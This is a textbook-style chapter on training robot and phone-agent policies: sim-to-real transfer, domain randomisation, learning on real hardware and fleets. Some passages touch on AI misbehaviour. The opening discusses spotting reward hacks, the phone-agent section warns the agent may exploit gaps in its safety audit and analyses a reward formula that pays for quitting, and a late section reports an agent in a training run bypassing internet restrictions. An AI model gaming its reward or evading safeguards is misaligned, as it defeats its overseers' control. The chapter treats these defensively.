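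People should also watch the episodes with the highest proxy reward, since successful hacks tend to appear there. An average over a thousand trips can look normal even when the top twenty all contain the same odd manoeuvre. The most suspicious episodes have an unusually high proxy reward but not an unusually high score on the separate measure. People need to repeat this check at several points during training and again whenever they enlarge the network, because Pan and colleagues saw behaviour change suddenly in agents whose earlier versions had looked fine.

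## Training in simulation and moving the policy to a real device

Engineers do most of this training and checking in a simulator first because they can run many copies of a machine side by side, experience is cheaper to collect, and crashes do no damage.

In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a policy to swing a pendulum upright by driving the small cart it hangs from. The policy worked in simulation, but on the lab equipment the motor voltage jumped from −6.5 to 9.1 volts within 0.02 seconds, the cart slipped as it reversed, and its plastic wheel broke after about two seconds.

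### Where the gap comes from

The simulation-to-real gap consists of the differences between the simulator and the target environment that make a policy do worse in the latter. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, measure its effect as

loss = (return of the best possible policy on the real system) − (return of the transferred policy on the real system)

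This formula doesn't use the simulated score. If the warehouse cart scores 9 in the simulator and 7 in the warehouse, and the best possible policy would score 7.5 in the warehouse, the loss is 0.5, not 2.

A wrong friction value in the simulator can be enough to cause an accident on the real device. A cart that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops within v²/(2μg) metres, where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity. At 2 metres per second, it needs 0.41 metres if the coefficient is 0.5 and 0.68 metres if it is 0.3. A policy trained in a simulator that uses 0.5 could learn to brake half a metre before a shelf, and the cart would then hit the shelf on a polished floor with a coefficient of 0.3.

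Mass matters too, because a loaded cart speeds up and turns more slowly than an empty one. Motors often deliver less than the policy requests. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, estimated that some leg motors of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, fall 20 to 26% short near their maximum torque. At 2 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second between sensing an obstacle and braking adds 20 centimetres to the stopping distance. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, also point to hysteresis, where the response to a command depends on earlier commands, and to clock drift between robots that have to act together.

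Real sensor readings are noisier than simulated ones, and rendered images differ from camera images in lighting, texture and shadow. Designers can sometimes remove these differences by simplifying the input. For example, Liu and colleagues converted each laser scan into a grid of free and blocked cells, which looks much the same in the simulator and in a real room. A policy may also learn to rely on a bug in the simulator, as the cart did when it wedged its wheel into a badly simulated shelf.

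### Fitting the simulator to the device

System identification estimates the physical parameters of the real device from recordings of its motion. Sobanbabu and colleagues did this for a Go2 carrying 4.7 kilograms, about a third of its own weight:

1. They excited the robot by running several existing walking policies and some hand-designed motions.
2. They recorded its commands and its response, using motion capture to track the body.
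3. They cut the recordings into short clips, started a simulated robot in the same state as the real one at the beginning of each clip, and replayed the recorded commands.
4. They compared the two motions and searched for the parameters that brought them closest together, trying many candidates in parallel.

In its simplest form, the search looks for the parameters θ (theta) that minimise

Σ ‖ real next state − simulated next state under θ ‖²

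The researchers added a penalty for straying too far from the robot's standard model. They also varied the length of the clips. Errors that build up slowly don't show up in very short clips, and in long ones the simulated robot drifts away from the real one whatever the parameters are.

The recording has to contain motions that depend on the parameter. A cart that rolls gently down an aisle moves the same way whether friction is 0.3 or 0.7, and only hard braking or a sharp turn reveals the difference. Fisher information measures how much a small change in a parameter would change the motion, compared with the noise. In a second stage, Sobanbabu and colleagues computed which commands would yield the most information, had the robot carry them out, and fitted the parameters again. The chosen commands led to faster movement and more jumps off all four legs, so collecting informative data can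 put more strain on the robot. The search therefore included a penalty for commands that would make the robot fall.

The table gives the errors of new policies trained in the fitted simulator and run on the real robot, relative to those of a policy trained without identification.

| Training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Speed tracking | Tilt tracking | Speed tracking, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
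| No identification | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No identification, wider randomisation | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| First-stage identification | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Both stages | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 | not tested |

The headline improvement of 42 to 63% excludes tilt tracking, which improved by 27%. Some of the gain came from a better motor model, which the comparison policies lacked. In a separate test, modelling each motor type's shortfall at high torque reduced the forward-jump error to 0.55, while scaling all torques by a constant raised it to 1.30.

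The fitted parameters were inaccurate. The body's estimated mass rose by 2.4 kilograms, although the load weighed 4.7 kilograms, and two of the rotational inertias rose much more than the load could explain. Even so, the fitted simulator predicted new recordings better than the standard one.

Such errors are common when the simulator lacks something that the real device has. Suppose the real cart has a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a braking delay of 0.1 seconds, but the simulator has no delay. At 2 metres per second, the real cart stops in 0.61 metres, and the simulator can match that only with a coefficient of about 0.34. That value gives the wrong stopping distance at other speeds. At 1 metre per second, the simulator predicts 0.15 metres, but the real cart needs 0.20. More recordings at 2 metres per second would not reveal the mistake, so engineers should check a fit on speeds and motions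 that they didn't use for fitting.

### Training over a range of simulators

In domain randomisation, the training program draws new values for friction, mass and other parameters at the start of each episode. The policy has to do well on average:

choose the policy π that maximises E[ V(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from ν

Here ξ (xi) is one set of parameters, V(π, ξ) is the return in the simulator with those parameters, and ν (nu) is the distribution the designers chose.

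The choice of ν can determine how the policy behaves. Suppose driving fast earns a reward of 12 an hour on a floor with good grip and −8 on a slippery one, while driving slowly earns 9 on both. If a fraction p of the simulated floors are slippery, driving fast earns 12 − 20p on average, which is more than 9 when p is below 0.15. A policy trained without slippery floors therefore drives fast and fails on the first slippery floor it encounters. If half the simulated floors are slippery, the policy drives slowly everywhere and earns 3 an hour less than it could in a warehouse with good grip.

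The case in between is the most worrying for safety. At p = 0.1 the policy has trained on slippery floors, yet fast driving still has the best average, at 10. Behavior that occasionally leads to a terrible result can still have the best average if that result is rare enough, so including a condition in training doesn't ensure that the policy handles it safely.

Sobanbabu and colleagues roughly doubled the ranges for the Go2 robot's mass and centre of mass and widened the range for its inertia. The error grew on four of the five tasks, which fits the pattern expected when a range is too wide.

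Xu and Tran saw something similar after the wheel broke. They first added a filter that moves the voltage only a thirtieth of the way towards the requested value every hundredth of a second, so a request to go from −10 to +10 volts changes the voltage by only 0.67 volts in the first step. They used the filter in training and on the hardware, and tried several randomisation schemes, widening the ranges gradually during early training. The "severe" test in the table adds noise to the simulated sensors and commands and alters the physical parameters.

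| Randomised in training | Reward, undisturbed | Reward, severe test | Swing-ups in severe test | On the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three motor parameters, ±5% | −1,371 | −1,747 | 100 of 100 | Worked |
| Four parameters, ±10% | −1,329 | −2,327 | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| All physical parameters, ±10% | −1,331 | −2,353 | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| None | −1,341 | −2,486 | 82 of 100 | Failed |

Of these four policies, the one that worked had the lowest reward in the undisturbed simulator but the most successful swing-ups in the severe test. Xu and Tran warn that training reward is a poor predictor of hardware performance. Judging by their results, the success rate under disturbance may be a better predictor, but a single working policy is weak evidence. The schemes also differed in several ways, so it isn't clear whether the narrower range or the choice of parameters made this policy work.

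Even the successful policy was much slower on the real machine. It brought the simulated pendulum near upright in about 2 seconds, while the lab system usually took 15 to 40 seconds to get it upright and stable. The separate policy for balancing the pendulum transferred to the hardware without randomisation because the lab model was accurate enough for that easier task.

### How to spend a limited number of real trials

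Identification takes time on the real device, while randomisation needs only computing time. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) studied how many real trials are worth making and how wide a range to train on afterwards. They used a simulated pendulum, with a second simulator standing in for the real device. They hid the second simulator's mass and length from the learner. The initial guess was 1.0 for both parameters, and the hidden values were 2.0 for mass and 1.5 for length.

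They varied the number of identification trials from 0 to 50 and the width of the randomisation from zero to ±50% around the estimate. For each combination they trained ten policies with soft actor-critic, for 250 runs in total. Returns are negative, and higher is better:

- Without any identification trials, the average return was between −771 and −717 at every width.
- With no randomisation, 5 trials raised it to about −420 and 10 trials to −344. Fifty trials brought it only to −337.
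- Once there was any real data, no randomisation at all gave the best result. The widest range lowered the return by 165 to 198.
- Without identification, randomising over the whole plausible range, which included the true values, gave −749.

The last result is the most useful because it rules out the explanation that randomisation failed only because its range missed the real pendulum. Rizvi and Tomar suggest that a policy trained to handle every plausible pendulum performs only moderately well on any one of them. They also say that the widest ranges may have needed more than the 75,000 training steps each policy got.

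The figure of ten trials depends on the setup. About five were enough with half the sensor noise, and close to fifty were needed with twice the noise. The trials used random motor commands, and better-chosen commands would probably have reduced the number needed. Some randomisation did help when the initial guess was further off and there were no identification trials.

The study also gives little evidence of how close the policies came to the best possible result. It compares them with its own best setting, which still had a parameter error of 0.64, down from 1.12 for the initial guess. More importantly, the second simulator used the same equations as the first, so it didn't test the policies against unmodelled delay, friction or contact, where randomisation should be most useful. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge this and recommend measuring first only for parameters that engineers can identify.

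### Estimating hidden parameters during use

Both methods so far produce one policy for all conditions. In the slippery-floor example, a policy that received the floor's grip as an input could drive the cart fast on good floors and slowly on slippery ones. With half the floors slippery, the cart would average 10.5 an hour instead of 9.

Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, tries to give the policy this knowledge. Training has two phases, both in simulation:

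1. The policy receives the true physical parameters as an extra input, usually compressed into a few numbers by a second network. It learns to act differently under different parameters.
2. The designers freeze the policy and train an adaptation module to predict that extra input from recent observations and actions. The simulator provides the correct answers.

On the real device, the policy uses the module's estimate instead of the true parameters. The weights of both networks stay fixed, so the policy adapts without further training. It can respond only to differences in parameters that the designers varied in the simulator.

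*Phys2Real* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this on a robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block into a target position. A small metal weight shifted the block's centre of mass, which changes how the block turns when pushed. Ten adaptation modules each estimated the centre of mass from the last ten steps, and the spread of their estimates formed part of the uncertainty. Before the task, GPT-5, a vision-language model, also estimated the centre of mass from photographs and gave an uncertainty for its estimate.

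They combined the two estimates by weighting each by 1/σ², where σ (sigma) is its uncertainty. The photographs gave 4.0 centimetres with an uncertainty of 1.4. If the modules gave 6.5 with an uncertainty of 0.7, the modules' estimate would count four times as much, and the combined value would be (4.0 + 4 × 6.5)/5 = 6.0 centimetres.

| What the policy used | Successes, weight at the top | Successes, weight at the bottom |
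|---|---|---|
| True centre of mass | 19 of 21 | 23 of 24 |
| Photographs and adaptation | 12 of 21 | 24 of 24 |
| Domain randomisation only | 5 of 21 | 19 of 24 |
| Adaptation only | 3 of 21 | 19 of 24 |
| Photographs only | 1 of 21 | 22 of 24 |

The parameter mattered, since a policy given its true value nearly always succeeded. But adaptation alone was no better than plain randomisation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adaptive policy's first estimate lay near the middle of the training range, and that the first few pushes then put the block in positions the policy couldn't handle. A walking robot gets information from every step, but an arm gets information about the block only while touching it. In one recorded run, the uncertainty rose again as soon as contact ended.

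The same problem would affect the cart, which can't estimate grip until it brakes or turns hard enough to nearly slip. A safe starting assumption is therefore as important as a good adaptation module when a hidden parameter could cause an accident.

Wang and colleagues also report that their method pushed a hammer into place in 78 seconds, compared with 91 for domain randomisation. With 15 trials each and a standard deviation of more than 40 seconds, the difference could easily be due to chance. All the tests used motion capture to track the object's position, so the results don't show how well the method works with the errors from an ordinary camera.

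Designers can also make the policy less dependent on the physics. In *IDEA*, the policy chooses high-level actions five times a second, and a conventional controller on each vehicle adjusts the motor commands until the vehicle has carried them out. For the warehouse cart, an action might be "move forward half a metre". If the floor is slippery, the controller corrects for it and the policy needn't know. Liu and colleagues derive the bound

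|real return − simulated return| ≤ γ × L × ε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount, ε (epsilon) is the average difference between the real and simulated states after one action, and L is how steeply the value changes with the state. With a discount of 0.99, the right-hand side is 99 × L × ε, so even small errors per action can matter.

Liu and colleagues report no collisions on two ground vehicles, and success rates more than 20% above those of randomisation and adaptation methods. The approach needs a controller that can produce the intended effect. For example, no controller can stop a cart within 0.5 metres if the tyres need 0.68 metres to stop it.

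### What the theory guarantees

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves how quickly domain randomisation improves with real data in a standard control problem. In this problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the command, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. An engineer runs N experiments with random commands, estimates the parameters, and then designs a controller in one of three ways. The first treats the estimate as exact. The second, robust control, minimises the worst-case cost over a confidence region around the estimate. The third, domain randomisation, minimises the average cost over that region.

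With enough data, the extra cost of domain randomisation compared with the best possible controller is at most about

(constant / N) × trace(H F⁻¹)

where F is the Fisher information from one experiment and H measures how quickly the control cost rises when the parameters are wrong. An error therefore matters most in a parameter that the controller is sensitive to and the data say little about. Apart from the constant, no method can improve on this rate. Trusting the estimate achieves it too, while the bound for robust control is larger.

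The result depends on the randomisation range shrinking as data accumulate. For a general range, the bound contains an extra term, 2 × trace(V H), where V is the variance of the randomised parameters. If the range is fixed, this term remains however many experiments the engineer runs. If the range is the confidence region, which shrinks with more data, the term falls as 1/N, like the rest of the bound. Rizvi and Tomar kept their ranges at a fixed percentage of the estimate, which may be why randomisation lowered their returns even with 50 trials.

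Trusting an estimate made from little data can be dangerous. In an example from Fujinami and colleagues, an uncontrolled state grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step, but the estimated factor is 1.01. The best controller for that estimate reduces the factor by 0.0424, so the engineer expects a factor of 0.968 and a state that shrinks toward zero. But the real factor with this controller is 1.0076, so the state doubles about every 90 steps.

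In their numerical tests, randomisation and robust control both stabilised a linear system with fewer experiments than trusting the estimate. Randomisation also did better on a pendulum when data were scarce, whereas Rizvi and Tomar found no benefit from it with as few as five trials. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the studies used different kinds of controller and different methods for choosing the ranges. Randomisation's advantage with little data is also unproven, and the theorem requires more data for randomisation than for trusting the estimate.

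Fickinger and colleagues studied whether designers can use existing recordings to choose the range. Their method, offline domain randomisation, fits the distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the centre and spread that give the recorded transitions the highest probability, averaged over the simulators in the distribution. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters with zero spread as the amount of data grows, so with unlimited data the method becomes system identification.

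The convergence theorems don't say how many recordings are enough. Both pieces of theory also rest on assumptions that a real cart may not meet:

| Assumption | Which result needs it | How the cart may break it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear motion and quadratic cost | Linear-quadratic | Tyres slip, motors reach their limits and collisions are sudden |
| Some setting of the simulator matches the real system exactly | Both | The simulator has no braking delay |
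| The data reveal the parameters | Both | Careful drivers never brake hard, and random commands are unsafe near people |
| The simulator gives every recorded transition some probability | Offline randomisation | Many simulators predict a single next state, so engineers have to add a noise model |
| The system behaves in the same way throughout the recordings | Both | Grip differs between aisles and the load changes |
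| The full state is observable | Both | The sensors don't show which way a person is about to walk |

Fickinger and colleagues examine what happens when some of these fail. If the recordings aren't informative enough, the method converges to a set of distributions that all explain the data equally well. For the cart, that set could include frictions of both 0.3 and 0.7. If no simulator in the family is correct, the method finds the one that fits the recordings best, which may not be the one that trains the best policy. Fujinami and colleagues don't resolve that case, even though many engineers use randomisation because their simulators are wrong in ways they can't list.

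### Choosing a method and recognising a failed transfer

The evidence favours measuring first and randomising over what remains uncertain. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Measure directly whatever is easy to measure. A scale gives the mass of the cart, and timestamps give its delays.
2. Change each remaining parameter in the simulator and see how much the motion changes. Parameters with little effect can keep their standard values.
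3. Identify the important ones from recordings that excite them, under conditions where a fall or skid does no harm. Check the result on other motions.
4. Randomise over the uncertainty that is left, including sensor noise and delay. If a condition is rare but dangerous, test it separately, because the average can hide it.
5. If a parameter changes from trip to trip, as load and grip do, add a sensor for it or a module that estimates it. Start from the safe end of the range until the estimate settles.
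6. If a conventional controller can reliably produce the intended movement, let the policy choose movements instead of motor commands.
7. Test the finished policy in simulation with added noise, and then on the real device at low speed.

If the policy still doesn't perform well enough, engineers can train it further on the device, but this has its own risks. The procedure also accounts only for the device's condition when the engineers measured it, not for later wear.

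Some failures can be detected in simulation before the policy runs on hardware. After the accident, Xu and Tran added moderate noise to their simulator, and the first policy produced the same violent voltage changes that had broken the wheel. Running this test beforehand would probably have prevented the damage. Commands that jump between their limits are a warning sign, even when the policy performs the simulated task well.

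A policy can also earn a high reward while failing completely. One of Xu and Tran's other policies never got the pendulum near upright in either the undisturbed simulator or the severe test, yet it scored about −915 and −912, far better than the policy that worked. A policy loses about 10 points per step while the pendulum hangs motionless, or 7,000 over a full test, so those runs probably ended early, perhaps because the cart left its track.

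Engineers can record the commands sent to the real device, replay them in the simulator, and check where the simulated motion differs from the real motion. If the two differ during hard braking but not during gentle driving, the simulator probably models friction, delay or the motor incorrectly. If the policy has an adaptation module, an estimate that stays at the edge of its training range suggests that the real value lies outside that range.

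An average error can make a failed transfer look only slightly inaccurate. In the easier pushing task, domain randomisation succeeded in 19 of 24 trials, but its average position error was 7.1 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 11.3. Success required an error below 3 centimetres, so the five failures must have missed by around 25 centimetres or more on average. A cart with the same pattern of errors would stop in the right place on most trips but occasionally end up well inside the area where people walk.

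## Learning on the real system

A policy that still performs poorly after training in simulation can keep learning on the real device. There it trains on real physics and encounters situations that nobody thought to simulate, such as flattened cardboard boxes that stick together.

### What real experience costs

Methods that need billions of samples, like the one that would have kept a single robot walking for fifteen months, are not feasible on a real system. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Smith, Kostrikov and Levine used a replay-based method to teach a four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes in the real world.

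Walking is a convenient task for this because a robot that gets up after a fall can carry on from where it is, whereas a robot that has folded a shirt can't practise again until someone unfolds it. If each attempt by the warehouse cart takes a minute and a worker then needs two minutes to put the boxes back, the cart makes 20 attempts an hour and stands idle for 40 minutes. Someone or something also has to judge each attempt. Learned reward models can do this, with the errors described earlier, but most of the projects below rely on people or on a separate rule for each task.

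Training on the real machine also wears it out and can break it, as happened with the pendulum's plastic wheel. Resets have a less obvious drawback, because if a worker frees the cart after every jam and returns it to the start, the cart never has to get out of a jam by itself. In normal use, there may be no worker nearby.

### How π∗0.6 learns from practice

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published a method that combines most of the current ideas. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, start from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Their method, RECAP, works as follows:

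1. The team trains the policy and a separate value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, from many tasks and robots.
2. It trains the policy further on demonstrations of the target task, such as folding shirts.
3. The robot attempts the task. In some attempts an expert watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong. People label every attempt as a success or a failure.
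4. The value function learns from all the attempts so far to estimate how many steps remain until success.
5. Software uses these estimates to mark each action as better or worse.
6. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, together with their marks. Steps 3 to 6 can then start again.

The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large penalty for failing. The value of a moment in a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps still to come. To mark an action, the software computes its advantage over the next N steps:

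advantage = rewards over those N steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value function estimates that a half-folded shirt needs another 400 steps. If the estimate falls to 300 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot instead crumples a sleeve and the estimate rises to 420 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 400 = −70.

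During training, an action whose advantage exceeds a threshold for the task gets the text "Advantage: positive" as an extra input, and any other action gets "Advantage: negative". The policy learns both kinds of action. When the robot is deployed, the software always supplies the positive text, so the policy produces the kind of action that was paired with that text in training.

RECAP does not use the policy gradients described earlier because those need the probability of each action. The π∗0.6 model generates movements by turning random noise into an action in several stages, which makes that probability hard to compute. Amin and colleagues tried a version of PPO on the same T-shirt data, but they had to restrict its updates severely to keep training stable, and it did much worse than RECAP. Imitating only the best actions gave a reasonable success rate, but the robot was slow.

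Human corrections always get the positive mark, regardless of the value function's estimate. This assumes that experts correct well, but Amin and colleagues admit that even experts intervene inconsistently and can't teach finer qualities such as speed. Corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not have found, while it learns to work faster from its own attempts.

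The robot runs a fixed policy, without learning, until the batch is complete. The team then retrains from the original pretrained model, because this helped avoid drift over several rounds. This is slow, but it gives engineers a finished version to test before each new round.

### What practice improved

Amin and colleagues tested folding T-shirts and shorts, folding eleven kinds of clothing, making a double espresso on a commercial machine, and assembling, labelling and stacking cardboard boxes. They measured the success rate and the number of successful completions per hour (throughput).

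Practice on the robot more than doubled throughput for the varied laundry and the espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. The baseline was the same model after task demonstrations but before practice. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry, for which the team tested only button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Physical Intelligence developed the model and made all these measurements itself.

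Each round of box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its starting level after the second. If each attempt took the ten minutes allowed per box in the test, one round would take 160 robot-hours. T-shirt folding used only 300 attempts per round, with no corrections. Its throughput rose by 50% over two rounds.

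In a narrower test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Practice therefore seems good at removing a known fault when someone can define it precisely and recreate it hundreds of times, neither of which is possible for a rare collision between a cart and a person.

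### Smaller updates and less robot time

RECAP retrains the whole policy. *RL-100* (2025) also applies reinforcement learning to manipulation on real robots, with a policy that generates actions from noise. *RL Token* (2026) keeps the large model frozen and uses human corrections in training a small actor-critic that adjusts the model's actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reran RL Token on five tasks, with a single robot for each, and average success rose from 81% to 85%.

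Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, address the delay that large models introduce between capturing an image and acting on it. Their model took 67 milliseconds to compute its next movements, and for three of the four tasks the team added another 100 milliseconds to imitate a weaker computer or a larger model. With the combined delay, a robot making 30 decisions a second would be acting on an image five steps old.

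In the Real-Time EXPO-FT method, the large model proposes several movements while the robot is still carrying out the previous one. A small second policy then uses the latest image to adjust each proposal within fixed limits, and a critic picks the option with the highest estimated value. The large model learns by imitating demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, while the small policy and the critic are trained with reinforcement learning.

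The tasks were balancing a ball on a plate, picking a block off a turning plate, taking an object from another robot and kicking a ball past a moving defender. With at most ten minutes of robot data per task, the average rose from 12.5 to 29 successes out of 30 (42% to 97%). About a third of that gain came from computing the next movement while the current one was still running, which didn't need reinforcement learning and raised the average to 18.

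The ten minutes do not include the demonstrations and the resets, some of which a person carried out. Thirty trials per task is also a small sample. A policy that fails one time in ten has about a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row, and training stopped as soon as any of the compared policies did so.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. Their method, LWD, starts with demonstrations, older attempts and recordings in which people deliberately explored failures. The robots then work for four hours and send their experience to a central computer, which updates the policy and sends back new versions as they work. During this stage, training changes only the part of the policy that produces movements, but it still updates the whole critic.

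The critic learns from both good and bad attempts, so an average value could hide a rare but repeatable success. LWD instead estimates the full range of values that stored actions have had in a situation and uses a value near the upper end as the target. Where the estimates are widely spread, it uses a lower target to avoid learning from overestimates.

| Method | What real experience changes | Robot experience | Human help | Reported result |
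|---|---|---|---|---|
| π∗0.6, box assembly | Whole policy and value function | 960 attempts a round, two rounds | Labels, resets, corrections in 360 attempts a round | About 90% for folding and for labelling |
| RL Token, as rerun | Small added policy and its critic | One robot per task | Corrections | 85% average over five tasks |
| Real-Time EXPO-FT | Large model by imitation, small policy and critic by reinforcement | Up to 10 minutes a task | Some resets, no corrections | 97% average over four tasks |
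| LWD | Movement-producing part of the policy, whole critic | About 60 robot-hours for eight tasks | Corrections when an operator sees a need | Average score of 0.95 |

The results in the last column aren't comparable because the tasks and measures differ. LWD's 0.95 combines success rates for restocking shelves with step scores for four longer tasks, such as making tea. A step earns half a point if the robot needs a second try. The longer tasks had five to eight steps each, and their average score was 0.91. If the robot lost points only on steps that failed outright, and steps failed independently, it would complete only 47 to 62% of these tasks without a failed step, but it would complete all of them if it lost points only for second tries.

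Still, LWD gives fairly direct evidence that fresh experience helps. On the longer tasks, the policy scored 0.79 after training on stored data and 0.91 after four hours with the fleet. Those hours included human corrections, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the robots' own attempts.

### Sharing experience across a fleet

A fleet of robots collects data faster, but people have to look after it. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats human labour as the main bottleneck and has two people supervise twelve robots. One takes over robots remotely, and the other walks among them, resets scenes and calls for help. After each attempt, a model divides the recording into segments of progress, idleness, failure and recovery, and the policy trains only on the useful ones.

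Zhai and colleagues report success rates of 80 to 95% on four tasks, with 1.7 to 4.2 times the throughput of the starting policy. For the same amount of human correction, adding the selected stretches made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large.

Having one remote operator for twelve robots is efficient for teaching, but it would be a poor way to prevent accidents, because the operator can control only one robot at a time. If each robot needed help 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more would need it at once about 12% of the time.

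In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, people first train the policy with demonstrations and corrections, and afterwards only label attempts and reset scenes. When an attempt fails, software takes roughly the last three seconds before the failure and searches the fleet's successful attempts for moments with similar camera images and joint positions. It then trains the policy more often on the robots' actions at those moments. The method needs no value function and is closer to selective imitation than to reinforcement learning.

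Average success on five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, measured in 120 trials per task on two robots that had not supplied training data. Success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots. But training on a small fleet of eight robots left the policy worse than before at packing the phone and assembling a stool.

One likely reason is that eight robots didn't produce enough varied successes to match the failures. Each robot worked for the same time, so larger fleets collected more data, and it isn't clear whether the number of robots matters in itself.

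In the same experiments, RECAP finished at 75% on phone packing, below its starting point. This is weak evidence against the method, since it got only one round of training, and Physical Intelligence's own box-assembly robot also got slower in its first round. LWD's developers also found that their method outperformed RECAP. These rankings deserve little weight until someone without a competing method runs such a comparison.

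A policy that imitates successes can learn unsafe behavior if each attempt is labeled only as a success or a failure. Suppose a cart delivers its box but brushes against a worker on the way. If the operator labels only the delivery, the software stores the whole trip as an example to follow. Labels for real machines should therefore record unsafe events separately.

### Training on phones with live accounts

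Real environments can also be digital. BlueLM-GUI, an agent from the phone maker vivo, operates apps by tapping, swiping and typing. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on hundreds of physical phones with current apps, live network connections and signed-in accounts. Simulated phones are easier to reset, but they lack many of the obstacles that stop an agent in practice, such as pop-up advertisements, expired logins and checks for automated activity.

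A wrong tap could spend real money, so an audit checks every action first and blocks any that involve payments, private data or prohibited content. The same audit runs in the product that vivo ships, so the agent trains under the restrictions it will have in use. However, any gap in the audit is also in the product, and the agent may learn to exploit it during training. Even a good audit will miss some of these actions. If 300 phones each attempted ten payments a day and the audit caught 99.9% of them, three would still go through every day.

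The agent has two actions for involving the user: it can ask a question when an instruction is unclear, and it can hand back control before a step such as a payment or deletion. To teach it when to stop, the developers collected about 5,000 examples of situations they couldn't stage at will, including payment checks and expired logins. When they evaluate recorded attempts, they count an attempt as a failure if any one of three evaluators finds a safety violation.

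The published reward formula has a fault that shows how easily such precautions can miss the score itself:

reward = 0.5 × (sub-goals reached / sub-goals needed) + 0.5 × (sub-goals needed / steps taken)

An agent that reaches all four sub-goals of a task in eight steps earns 0.75, while one that gives up after a single step earns 2. According to the accompanying explanation, the second term measures how many of the steps were needed, so the program probably counts differently. Calculating by hand what an agent would earn by quitting, as recommended earlier for the cart, catches this sort of error before training starts.

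BlueLM-GUI scored 87.4 on vivo's own benchmark, 5.1 points ahead of the best closed model, and 84.9 on AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs on simulated phones. These scores mostly measure whether the agent completes tasks, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the audit works.

### Irreversible actions, bystanders and leaks

Before each automatic data-collection run, vivo's system closes the phone's apps and clears the data of the one it will use. This resets the phone but can't recall a sent message or cancel an order. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* also notes that developers can't re-run a corrected step from the middle of an old attempt, because they can't restore the phone's earlier state. In physical tasks, nobody can restore a cut fruit or a broken cup either. Designers can list irreversible actions and require a person's approval for each, or have the system practise with harmless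 substitutes such as cold water and empty boxes.

Training on live accounts can also affect people who never agreed to take part, such as those who receive messages or the shops that receive orders. For some of its data collection, vivo gives phones their own SIM cards and imitates the acceleration of human touches to evade the apps' checks for automation. This makes the data more realistic, but it also bypasses a protection that the app makers installed.

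A cart moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 metres before it starts to brake if its operator needs one second to notice a problem and react. The stopping distances calculated earlier bring the total to about 2.4 to 2.7 metres. Human corrections can teach a policy to keep its distance from workers in the aisle, but they come too late to protect the first one who steps out in front of the cart. Early training should therefore take place in a closed area at low speed, with a fallback controller that can stop the cart without human input.

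The software around the policy can also cause accidents. In the 96-robot experiment, something failed about every 22 minutes across the fleet, or roughly once every 35 hours per robot. These faults took up only 1.3% of robot time. But when a robot's control program crashes and restarts, a command computed for the robot's old position can still arrive from the data centre. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a system that attaches an identifier to each command, so that the restarted program discards any from before the restart. Without this check, the robot could make a sudden wrong movement with no error message.

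Training environments may also be less isolated than their designers assume. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Similarly, a practice cart's repeated trial deliveries could trigger real orders if its dock scanner still feeds the live stock system. Engineers should therefore give training devices separate accounts and spending limits, allow only the network connections they need, and try to get around these restrictions themselves before the agent starts exploring.

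## Fitting learning onto an edge device

The warehouse cart could learn on its own computer or leave the learning to a central one, as the 16 robots in the LWD project did. The choice affects how soon the cart can correct a mistake, what happens when the wireless link fails, and who can check an update before the cart acts on it.

### Where the learning can happen

Learning can run on the device, on a server in the same building, in a distant data centre, or across many devices that share their updates. In the last arrangement, called federated learning, each device trains its own copy of the policy and sends only its parameter changes to a server, which averages them and sends the result back.

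| | On the device | Nearby server | Cloud | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before an update takes effect | Short, if the device is fast enough | Under a second to minutes | Often hours or days | One round, which slow devices can hold up |
| What leaves the device | Nothing | Experience, within the building | Experience or summaries of it | Parameter changes, which can still reveal something about the experience |
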